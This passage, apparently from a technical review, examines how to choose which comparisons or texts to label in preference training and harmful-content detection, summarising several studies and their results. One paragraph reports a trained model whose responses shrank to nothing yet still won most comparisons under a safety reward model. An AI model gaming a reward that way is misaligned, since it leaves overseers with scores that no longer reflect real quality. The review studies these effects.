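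With d features, each query adds at least Γ² to a total that can't exceed roughly d, ignoring logarithms. The number of queries is therefore at most about d/Γ². Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. Setting Γ in proportion to Δ/√d gives a limit of

$$\text{queries} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The limit doesn't depend on the length of the stream, but halving Δ quadruples the limit. Near-ties between the best responses therefore make the guarantee very weak. To set the threshold, developers must also know Δ or find a suitable value by trial and error.

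For real language models, Ji and colleagues replace u with the predicted difference in reward. Their practical method queries a pair if the difference is below 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted preference under 82%. Otherwise, it trains the model on its own prediction, called a *pseudo-label*. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this version.

They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, using one pass through about 62,000 stored comparisons. The results below are scores on six standard benchmarks. Two are listed separately: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of math problems.

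| Training | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| All labels | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| All labels, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| Threshold 1.5, pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| Threshold 1.0, pseudo-labels | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| Threshold 1.0, no pseudo-labels | 40,000 | 58.44 | 41.62 | 28.73 |

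Ji and colleagues emphasize that the method slightly beat full training with about half the labels. However, ordinary training that stopped at 35,700 labels achieved 96% of the full run's improvement, so most of the saving was available without a selector. The method's lead over that shorter run comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, the method averaged 61.7 and the shorter run averaged 62.0. Ji and colleagues give no margins of error, so such small differences could be due to chance.

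Selection alone produced no gain. Without pseudo-labels, the method averaged between 58.4 and 58.5 at three thresholds, although it used more labels than the shorter run.

Pseudo-labels may also make the model overconfident. With the threshold at 1.0, the method requested 16,000 labels with pseudo-labels and 40,000 without them. Training a model on its own predictions probably widens its predicted differences, so more pairs pass the threshold without a query. At 16,000 labels, the math score fell to 20.39, well below its starting value.

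### Choosing prompts by preference variance

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) propose spending the labeling budget on prompts that lead to responses of very different quality. They contrast "How to hack a computer?", where responses range from refusals to harmful instructions, with "Are you an AI assistant?", which produces nearly the same answer every time.

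Their score, *preference variance*, takes n responses to a prompt and uses an existing reward model to predict the preference between every two of them. If p_ij is the predicted probability that response i beats response j, then

$$\text{PVar} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The score is zero if all responses are equally good and approaches 0.25 if every comparison is certain. It measures the spread over pairs of responses, while ensemble variance measures disagreement about one pair. The score also depends on more than the best and worst responses. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3 give a score of 0.08, and rewards of 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3 give 0.12, though the largest difference is 3 in both.

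Guo and colleagues prove that the average DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times PVar^(1/3). For any cutoff c, pairs with predictions within c of 50% contribute an amount proportional to c at most. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs make up a share of at most PVar/c². The bound therefore has the form

$$K_1 c + K_2 \frac{\text{PVar}}{c^2}$$

and it is smallest when c is proportional to PVar^(1/3). An eightfold drop in preference variance halves the largest possible gradient. A high score allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. The practical version also contains error terms that grow if the reward model is inaccurate or if the language model changes a lot during training.

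In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. They used two datasets and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares their responses with a reference model's. After a correction for response length, models trained on the top half scored 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than those trained on a random half, with an average gain of 1.9. They also scored 1.2 to 2.4 points higher on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard.

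The same reward model chose the prompts and supplied the labels. It scored both responses to each prompt before choosing, so the labels were already available during selection. The experiment therefore shows that some prompts are better training material than others, but it provides little evidence about how well a selector can find them when the labels are unknown. Someone also had to pay for the labels that trained the reward model.

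A second experiment used the labels that come with the UltraFeedback dataset. Guo and colleagues call these human annotations, though the ratings came from GPT-4. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The experiment did not test a random 10%, so it doesn't show how much selecting by variance helped. Ji and colleagues' shorter run suggests that a random fraction of such a dataset may do almost as well as the whole.

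### Newer models and several judges

Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models of roughly 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) on prompts covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They selected data with Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest difference in reward. Three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges and supplied the labels.

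The paper reports 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs each. Its main measure is the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those it gave before this training. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all six with GPT-5 judges, and the selector had the higher one in 10. On harmlessness, for example, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.1% with random labels and 66.4% with selected ones when GPT-5-mini was the judge. With Qwen2.5-7B and the full GPT-5, the figures were 54.7% and 49.0%, so training on the selected labels produced no improvement by this measure.

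A high win rate can hide serious damage to a model. In one Gemma-2B run, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, yet the empty responses won more than 70% of the time when scored by a reward model for safety. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

On this measure, the selector did better than random selection in some cases. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness, random selection lowered its accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with the safety judge and 12.4 points with the weakest judge. With the selector, accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value. The 9.6-point average has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what three runs would produce if one lost 28 points and the others lost nothing. The selector seems to have prevented occasional large drops in accuracy without improving the typical run.

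The selector didn't prevent every large drop in accuracy. On general instructions, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods with one judge. With another judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points using the selector but gained 1.1 using random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six cases with random selection and in three with the selector.

Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one selector, two sources of prompts, and models with at most 7 billion parameters. They leave open whether the result holds for models with 70 billion or more. None of their labels came from people.

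### The computing cost of selection

A selector that compares responses must generate many that it discards. Random selection needs two responses per label. For summaries, Muldrew and colleagues' largest-difference rule needed 4,096 responses to find 128 pairs, or 32 per label. Their combined rule also required generating eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts to estimate entropy, for a total of about 540 per label.

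In Oh and colleagues' test, each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the selector, about 20 times the 9 seconds it took with random selection. When an AI judge supplies the labels, the extra time would be better used to label more randomly chosen comparisons.

If people did the labeling, the selector would pay for itself by saving one label per cycle, because the 172 seconds of computing it added per cycle on one processor would probably cost less than five minutes of a labeler's time. The main objection to the selector is that it didn't save any labels.

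Comparisons on live traffic require generating extra responses, because an assistant normally gives one response to each request. To choose 500 comparisons from a day's traffic by their predicted differences, the imaginary service would have to generate 100,000 second responses, or 200 per label. It could avoid most of these by scoring the prompt or the first response alone, then generating a second response only for the interactions it selects.

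### Are the ensemble members too similar?

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble failed because all its members started from the same pretrained model. Only the final layer began with different random values, and each member trained on a random half of the labels. They suggest pretraining several models separately but didn't test this.

The explanation fits the weak correlation between variance and error, and the better results of 2017, when the ensemble members had no pretraining in common. But it can't explain the other failures. Plain uncertainty sampling, which doesn't depend on disagreement, did no better than the ensemble methods in the same experiment, and Oh and colleagues' selector didn't use an ensemble. Google DeepMind, however, later reported a tenfold saving with an ensemble that chose which responses to compare.

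Adding members raises the correlation slowly, by 0.11 when going from three members to 42. Gleave and Irving guess that thousands might be enough. Using that many would require a much more compact design than separate copies of the model.

### Are the chosen labels too noisy?

A selector that looks for close comparisons will find many near-ties, whose labels are mostly noise. Gleave and Irving think this kind of noise varied so much between their comparisons that it hid the epistemic uncertainty they were looking for. When reward models disagree with labelers 38% of the time, the 1/ν limit from learning theory would also keep the guaranteed saving below threefold.

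The judge's reliability matters too. Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, but GPT-3.5 only about 60%. A judge that picked one response 72% of the time and the other 28%, independently on each attempt, would be about as consistent as GPT-3.5. Labels this inconsistent would be a poor basis for deciding between two similar responses.

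Several results support the noise explanation. Ji and colleagues queried close comparisons and gained nothing without pseudo-labels. Muldrew and colleagues gained by querying pairs with large predicted differences, which are probably also easier to judge. The five-member ensemble described earlier was right on only 59% of the comparisons on which its members disagreed most. More training would fix some of those errors, but others may come from near-ties that no amount of data would settle.

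Mutual information, which leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, is supposed to avoid this problem. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to score preference comparisons. But the score is only as good as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which Gleave and Irving's ensemble estimated poorly.

Oh and colleagues' selector didn't consistently beat random selection either, but noise doesn't explain why. It chose comparisons with large differences instead of near-ties, and many of its labels came from reward models, which produce the same label every time.

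### Is there little left to gain?

Oh and colleagues offer a different explanation. A modern language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, so preference training mainly adjusts its style, and a varied random sample is enough for that. If they are right, choosing comparisons carefully should make little difference.

Some of the other experiments suggest the same thing. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training achieved nearly all its improvement with little more than half the data. The advantage of selection in Muldrew and colleagues' review task shrank as labels accumulated. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, the half of the prompts with the *lowest* preference variance did only 0.65 points worse on average than a random half, so a selector had little to gain by choosing among the prompts.

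If any sample would do, the selector shouldn't have done much worse than random in some cases, such as when Qwen3-1.7B fell from 85.1% to 66.4%. The selector may have done harm by making the sample too narrow. Its entropy score and its reward difference are both sums over tokens, so both tend to favor long responses. A model trained mostly on long, unusual exchanges could easily do worse on ordinary ones. Oh and colleagues didn't test this, but developers could check it by comparing the length and topics of the selected prompts with those of a random sample.

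*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* argues on theoretical grounds against choosing prompts uniformly at random when the labeling budget is small. Random selection looks strong in these experiments partly because researchers had already assembled the datasets for preference training, so most items were worth labeling. Live traffic contains far more routine requests, and most of the labels in a random sample would go to them.

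Another limit is that the selector can choose only from stored comparisons. Gleave and Irving point out that these may not include any especially informative pairs, and that the reward model could learn more from new pairs of summaries written to be informative.

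## How much is saved by choosing which responses to compare?

A system that writes its own responses can produce several for each prompt and ask a labeler to compare the two that would be most informative, rather than relying on stored pairs. The largest reported savings in preference learning come from choosing pairs this way.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. Its best method, *double Thompson sampling*, makes two random draws from the reward model's range of plausible rewards, takes the top response under each draw, and has the two compared. It reached high performance with far fewer queries, and both the uncertainty estimates and the rule for choosing pairs mattered. However, the labels were used to train only the reward model, while the language model that wrote the responses stayed fixed.

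### Choosing two of sixteen responses

In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, let the language model learn as well. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and repeated four steps:

1. Take 64 new prompts and have the current language model write 16 responses to each.
2. For each prompt, let the 100 members of an ensemble predict the preference for all 120 possible pairs. Request a label for the pair on which the predictions have the highest variance.
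3. Update the reward model with the 64 labels.
4. Update the language model using the rewards, and go on to the next 64 prompts.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so a label would show which is better.

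As a rough estimate, suppose 12 of the 16 responses give one answer and 4 give another. Only 48 of the 120 possible pairs contain both answers, so 60% of random labels would compare two versions of the same answer. If only differences in content matter, one label on a pair with different answers is worth 2.5 labels on random pairs. With a split of 15 to 1, it is worth eight.

The ensemble also differs from the one that failed in Gleave and Irving's experiment. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks to the main reward estimate. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. Where there are labels, the second network learns to cancel the first one's random contribution. Elsewhere the random contributions remain, so the members disagree. The 100 members add less than 5% to the model's parameters in total.

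With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method performed as well as ordinary training did with 200,000. At five minutes per label, that is about 1,700 hours of work instead of 16,700. The imaginary service, at 500 labels a day, would need 40 days instead of 400.

### Separating online updates from pair selection

The tenfold figure compares two methods that differ in much more than the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues tested four methods in total:

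| Method | Who writes the responses | Which pair gets a label | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original model | random | after all labels are in |
| Periodic | the latest retrained model | random | every 25,600 labels |
| Online | the current model | random two of 16 | every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | the current model | highest variance among 16 | every 64 labels |

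Fresh responses help because an improved model needs feedback on the mistakes it makes now. Offline training keeps collecting labels for responses that the improved model would no longer write. The periodic method only partly fixes this, and it had no advantage at 20,000 labels because it first retrains the model at 25,600.

The online and information-directed methods differ mainly in which pair gets the label. The information-directed reward model also has a more complex final layer, but Asghari and colleagues found that this didn't improve the other methods. The savings from the two changes multiply. If N is the number of labels that a method needs to reach a given win rate, then

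$$\frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{directed}}} = \frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{online}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{online}}}{N_{\text{directed}}}$$

The left side is more than 10 when the information-directed method has 20,000 labels. The last factor is the saving from pair selection alone. Asghari and colleagues plot all four methods and say both changes produced large gains, but they give a ratio only for the comparison with offline training. Suppose the online method had needed 60,000 labels. Online updating would then account for a factor of 3.3 and pair selection for a factor of 3. The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter article about the experiment, notes that periodic and plain online training helped but didn't close the gap, so pair selection contributed something, but less than tenfold.

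Part of the gain over offline training comes from using the labels better. The offline method trains its language model on random pairs of responses, while both online methods also use the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The online methods also include what the paper calls an *affirmative nudge*. If the reward model predicts that response Y beats response Y′ with probability p, training strengthens or weakens Y in proportion to

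$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could adopt it without any selector.

### Simulated labels and the thousandfold projection

All 200,000 labels were simulated rather than collected from people. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback scored both responses, and a random draw using the Bradley-Terry formula then picked the winner. The labels were therefore noisy, but the noise followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed, which real labelers' choices may not fit.

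The same simulator also measured the results, as a win rate against the original model on 1,000 new prompts. If the simulator favored confident phrasing, for example, a model that quickly learned to write that way would look more efficient. Asghari and colleagues say they don't provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

They also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. To get this figure, they fit the following curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

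$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constant b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to

$$n^{\,b_{\text{directed}}/b_{\text{offline}} - 1}$$

The saving grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if the ratio of the two exponents is about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. A 1,000-fold saving at that point means the offline method would need a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as it received in the experiment. The curve assumes that either method would eventually win every comparison with enough labels. If offline training levels off earlier, no number of labels would let it catch up.

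### Large gaps against high uncertainty

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that labeling the most uncertain pair of responses can be a poor way to choose training data. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 prompts. A 20-member ensemble estimated each response's reward r and its uncertainty σ, and a selector picked two of the 30 responses to each prompt. A large language model then scored both, and the higher-scoring response won.

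One of their selectors, InfoMax, picks the pair whose predicted preference has the widest range of plausible values. Another, DeltaUCB, picks the pair that could plausibly have the largest difference in reward:

$$(r_j + \beta\sigma_j) - (r_k - \beta\sigma_k)$$

Here β sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. Suppose β = 1 and the selector has four responses: an excellent one with a predicted reward of 3 ± 0.2, a poor one with 0 ± 0.2, and two erratic ones with 1.5 ± 1 each. InfoMax compares the two erratic responses, because each one's chance of winning could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. DeltaUCB compares the excellent response with the poor one, although the ensemble's predictions already give the excellent one at least a 93% chance of winning.

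The table below shows the results when Melikidze and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the chosen pairs. The quality gap is the average difference between the scores of the winning and losing responses, which are scored from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the improvement in percentage points, first for the trained language model on four benchmarks and then for a separate reward model on RewardBench 2.

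| Selector | Pair it looks for | Quality gap | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two responses | 0.96 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain pair | 0.51 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two likely winners | 0.27 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | a likely winner and a likely loser | 2.78 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible gap | 2.59 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
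| DeltaQwen | a large and a small model's responses, without a label | 1.63 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs, so the method needed at most a sixth as many labels. One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, accounts for much of the difference. On the other three benchmarks, double reversed Thompson sampling still gained an average of 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset, or a third fewer labels.

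The reward-model gain may not be reliable. Melikidze and colleagues chose the selectors' settings from 12 combinations based on their benchmark results, whereas random selection had no settings to tune. When they repeated the two large-gap methods five times, the language models gained 11.4 and 10.1 points on average, still well ahead of random selection. The reward models gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as with random pairs. Settings may partly explain this, because the best ones for training language models differed from the best ones for training reward models.

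### Why a predictable comparison can still be useful

DPO makes the winning response more probable and the losing one less probable. If the two are nearly identical, these changes largely cancel. If they are different but equally good, the direction of the change depends on a noisy label. A pair with a large gap in quality avoids both problems. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such pairs give a less noisy training signal than comparisons between two strong answers.

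InfoMax also picked mostly responses from small, old models, because their quality was hard to predict. Its winning responses had an average score of 3.7, compared with 4.5 for random selection. Resolving uncertainty about these responses taught the language model little about what a good answer looks like.

Double Thompson sampling failed for the opposite reason. It found excellent responses but compared them with other excellent responses, which left the language model with almost no contrast to learn from. Such comparisons may still be a sensible way to find the best response to a prompt.

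However, a highly predictable label may not be worth collecting. DeltaQwen assumes that a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. It used no labels and had the best result under DPO. Much of the benefit of large gaps must therefore come from the contrast between the responses, not from information in the label. But DeltaQwen's data produced a poor reward model and did worse than random pairs under two other training methods.

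Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyze in theory how comparisons can be uninformative. In one of their examples, the learner always compares its current response with one from a fixed, weak reference model. The current response almost always wins (under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 5 points higher has a 99.3% chance of winning), so the learner can't find out which of two good responses is better.

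Their other example has one good response and two equally bad ones. An existing algorithm keeps sampling the bad responses because its estimates of how each compares with the good one are uncertain. But it draws both responses in a comparison from the same model, so it mostly compares the bad responses with each other, which can't resolve that uncertainty. With a maximum reward of 1 and a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for moving away from the original model, this has at least a 16% chance of continuing for 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous version, which also keeps improving.

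### Querying pairs whose winner is undecided

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite of large gaps, because they want to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed collection. For each pair, their method estimates the difference in reward, m, and a margin of error, D. It then queries the pair with the highest *remaining uncertainty*:

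$$D - |m|$$

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2 ± 1.5 and another has 0.2 ± 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range lies above zero, so the better response is already clear and the remaining uncertainty is −0.5. The second range runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so either response could be better, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.4. This method therefore selects the second pair, while selecting by ensemble variance in the predicted reward would choose the first.

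Zhao and Jun prove that the selection rule can make a large difference to the number of labels needed. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and the true difference in reward is 1 for all but one of them and ε for the last. A rule based only on the margin of error keeps querying all the pairs about equally and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their method drops the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 1/ε² term remains in both cases, so near-ties need many labels even with their method.

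Zhao and Jun tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained only the final layer of the reward model and kept the underlying 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fixed. Across 50 runs, the method's reward models consistently predicted held-out preferences better than those trained using random selection or four other selection methods. These reward models were also better on average at picking the best of eight new responses, but some differences were too small to rule out chance. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the final language model.

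### Why the results conflict

The table compares these studies with two from the previous section that found no reliable benefit.

| Study | What the selector chose | Main baseline | Who labeled | What the study measured | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | stored pairs | random pairs | people | reward-model accuracy | none measurable |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | prompts and pairs | random selection | reward models and AI judges | the final model | none consistent |
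| Asghari and colleagues | two of 16 responses | offline training | a simulator | the final model | over tenfold, including online updating |
| Melikidze and colleagues | responses from two of 30 models | random pairs | an AI judge | both | sixfold or more for the final model under DPO |
| Zhao and Jun | stored pairs | random pairs and other selectors | people | mainly reward-model accuracy | better accuracy |

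Differences in how varied the available responses were probably explain much of the conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also tested a selector that looks for large differences, but its responses came from one small model at a time, so there were fewer large differences to find. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a model of 671 billion parameters with one of 0.5 billion. When they limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain from double reversed Thompson sampling fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 9.0. The 1.7-point gain is more relevant to a deployed assistant, which usually writes all its responses with one strong model. Asghari and colleagues used a single model, but they chose pairs for disagreement rather than quality gaps.

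The one-sixth figure also depends partly on the training method, DPO, which made poor use of random pairs. With SimPO, an alternative that adjusts rewards for response length, random pairs improved the language model by 16.6 points and double reversed Thompson sampling improved it by 18.1, a difference about as large as the normal variation between runs. Switching from DPO to SimPO with random pairs gained 12 points, more than choosing pairs gained under DPO.

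The two largest savings relied on artificial labels. Of the two experiments with human labels, one found no measurable gain and the other found a modest one. The human experiments also used stored pairs, so it isn't clear whether the smaller gains were due to the labels or to the lack of choice over which responses to pair. A test in which people label pairs chosen from newly written responses, with random pairs from the same responses as the baseline, would help to settle this.

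Savings can also look larger when the count leaves out earlier labels. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on Skywork Reward V2, a reward model already trained on many comparisons. Developers in a new field without such a model would have to buy labels before the selector could detect a large gap.

Finally, a selector can help the reward model without helping the language model. Pairs chosen by InfoMax were slightly better than random pairs for training a reward model but clearly worse for training a language model with DPO. Developers can't learn much about a selector's effect on one model from a study that measures only its effect on the other.

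### What applies to live interactions

The tenfold and sixfold savings don't help a service decide whether to label a live interaction. In both experiments, every prompt received a label or came up in order from a fixed list, and the selector chose only which responses to compare. Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest adding it. If random labeling would label a failure once in 200 occurrences, picking better pairs of responses doesn't make that failure more likely to get a label.

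Pair selection can still make each label more useful after the service has chosen an interaction. The imaginary service could choose its 500 interactions first and then generate 15 extra responses for each, or 7,500 a day. The models could also learn online. With 500 labels a day, a batch of 64 would arrive about every three hours. Developers would probably update a separate copy that often and test it before giving it to users.

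Choosing which responses to compare only works for labels that compare responses. If developers want to know whether the assistant's actual answer was harmful, there is no pair to choose. An agent that has just moved money or deleted files also can't repeat the task 15 times on the same accounts or files, so developers would need a simulation to produce alternatives.

Zhao and Jun's experiment comes closer to the live decision because their selector chooses among different prompts. One of the rules they compared it with, adapted from streams, went through the pairs in random order and queried the first one for which the lower end of the estimated reward difference was below a threshold. This rule trailed their method by the most when the reward models picked among eight responses. But the researchers had arranged every pair with the preferred response first, so the rule could single out pairs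 whose label contradicted a confident prediction. A live selector can't do this because the label doesn't exist yet. Some of those contradictions were probably labeling errors, so the poor result is weak evidence about how a well-designed selector would perform on a stream.

A service could also use the variance score to choose prompts, by scoring each prompt by the highest variance among its possible pairs and querying only those above a threshold. With 16 responses per prompt, this would require 1.5 million extra responses a day, although the service could first filter the traffic with a score that needs less compute. Neither of the two large experiments compared such a rule with choosing prompts at random.

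## How much is saved when the interactions that matter are rare?

A selector had little to gain in most of the preference experiments because nearly every stored comparison was worth labeling, but most live traffic is not. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to detect harmful text in the traffic of its language models. Self-harm content appeared in 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and hateful threats in 0.017%. At these rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four cases of self-harm and one or two hateful threats. Collecting 1,000 cases of self-harm would require labeling 2.5 million random prompts. Even at 30 seconds each, that is about 21,000 hours of work, or a year's work for ten people.

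A selector can also improve more on random labeling when the relevant cases are rare. If they make up half the traffic, a perfect selector finds twice as many as random labeling does for the same number of labels. If they make up 0.04%, it finds 2,500 times as many, provided that the traffic contains enough of them.

Rarity also makes labeling errors more harmful. Labelers might recognize every case of self-harm but also wrongly mark 1% of harmless texts. Among 10,000 random texts, they would mark the 4 real cases and about 100 harmless texts. If a selector chose 10,000 texts of which 2% were real cases, they would mark 200 real cases and 98 harmless texts.

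Ordinary quality checks don't reveal such problems, because a labeler who marked everything harmless would be right about self-harm 99.96% of the time. Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten texts in each category that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier considered more than 50% likely to be undesired.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

The classifier covers five broad categories and three severe subcategories. OpenAI's developers chose new training examples for it in three steps:

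1. Draw a large random sample of live traffic, mask personal information, and score every text with the latest classifier.
2. Pick texts by three routes at once: some at random, some at random from those that score above a threshold for a category, and some with scores closest to 0.5.
3. Combine the picks and sample from them again, with weights that increase the variety.

The weights are proportional to the square root of the number of texts that share certain metadata, which Markov and colleagues don't specify. If it were the customer's account, an account with 10,000 picks would get ten times as many labels as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

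They compared the procedure with random selection. Both runs started with 6,000 labeled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 texts from live traffic, labeled about 2,000 of them and added these to the training data, for a total of about 6,000 new labels per run. About 40% of the texts the procedure selected were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

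| Category | Random | Selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |

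The highest ratio is the least certain because it depends on only about two hateful threats, or 0.03% of 6,000 random labels. Another random sample could easily have contained one or five. The selector found roughly 40, so the ratio would then have been about 40 or 8.

Self-harm remained rare even among the selected texts, with about 111 cases in 6,000 labels. The selector had scored 1.5 million texts, which probably contained between 600 and 1,350 cases, so it left most of the cases unselected. The same labels also had to cover seven other categories.

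Selection also produced better classifiers. Markov and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are undesired, and *recall* is the share of undesired texts that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses scores about the category's share of the traffic, which is close to zero for rare categories. After three rounds, the selected labels had raised the score in every category more than the random labels had. Markov and colleagues report a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories.

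They ran each strategy only once and measured the results on about 5,500 texts from live traffic. If they drew those texts at random, the set contained between two and five cases of self-harm and one or two hateful threats. Accuracy figures based on so few cases could change a lot with a different test set. They also didn't test the three routes separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether high or borderline scores were better for choosing texts to label.

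For some subcategories, several rounds of selection still found hardly any cases. OpenAI's developers then gave GPT-3 a few real examples, had it write similar texts, and sent these to labelers, which improved the classifier. But training on many generated texts that nobody had checked made the classifier worse.

Labels from live traffic were hard to replace. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public and 69,000 synthetic examples scored 0.086 on self-harm. Adding 60,000 labeled examples from live traffic raised the score to 0.621.

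### Finding more cases and needing fewer labels

The ratios in the table measure *yield*, the number of undesired texts found per label. A saving in labels is a different quantity. If n(a) is the number of labels a method needs to reach accuracy a, then

$$\text{yield ratio} = \frac{\text{share of cases among selected texts}}{\text{share of cases among random texts}}, \qquad \text{label saving} = \frac{n_{\text{random}}(a)}{n_{\text{selected}}(a)}$$

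Random selection would have needed about 124,000 labels to find as many self-harm cases as the selector found with 6,000. This would be a 20.6-fold saving if accuracy depended only on the number of cases and each selected case improved the classifier as much as a randomly chosen one. If selected cases were half as useful, the saving would be about tenfold.

Real cases found by the above-threshold route could well be less useful, because it picks texts that the classifier already recognizes. The fiftieth forum post that openly describes self-harm adds little to the first forty-nine. If a selector queried only texts with a predicted probability of 99% or more, nearly all of them might be real cases, giving a yield ratio in the thousands. But when a label confirms a 99% prediction, the resulting update to the model is scaled by only 0.01, the gap between the prediction and the label.

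The yield could also understate how useful the selected labels are, because the harmless texts that a selector picks are often near misses, such as a question about first aid for cuts. These borderline cases are harder to learn than obvious ones, and their labels help the classifier learn where the boundary lies.

Markov and colleagues stopped both runs at about 6,000 labels, so their experiment shows that selection gave higher accuracy for the same number of labels, but not how many labels it saved. Measuring the saving would require labeling more randomly chosen interactions until the second classifier was as accurate as the first.

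When a label also leads to action, yield is useful in itself. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (Chung, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a financial company whose analysts look for employees who email company data to their personal accounts. Each real case they find is a possible leak that the company can investigate. Only 4% of the emails that an earlier automated detector flagged were real anomalies, so analysts had to check about 25 to find one.

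Chung and colleagues split two weeks of outbound email, about 320,000 messages, into eight chronological rounds. The analysts mostly labeled the messages with the highest predicted risk, along with a few uncertain and random ones. The researchers took this method from an earlier study of credit-card fraud, partly because analysts may be more motivated when they regularly find real anomalies. Cases that are hard for the model to classify are also often hard for analysts. These analysts couldn't open the emails and had to judge by details like subject lines and attachment names, so many labels for borderline messages would have been little better than guesses.

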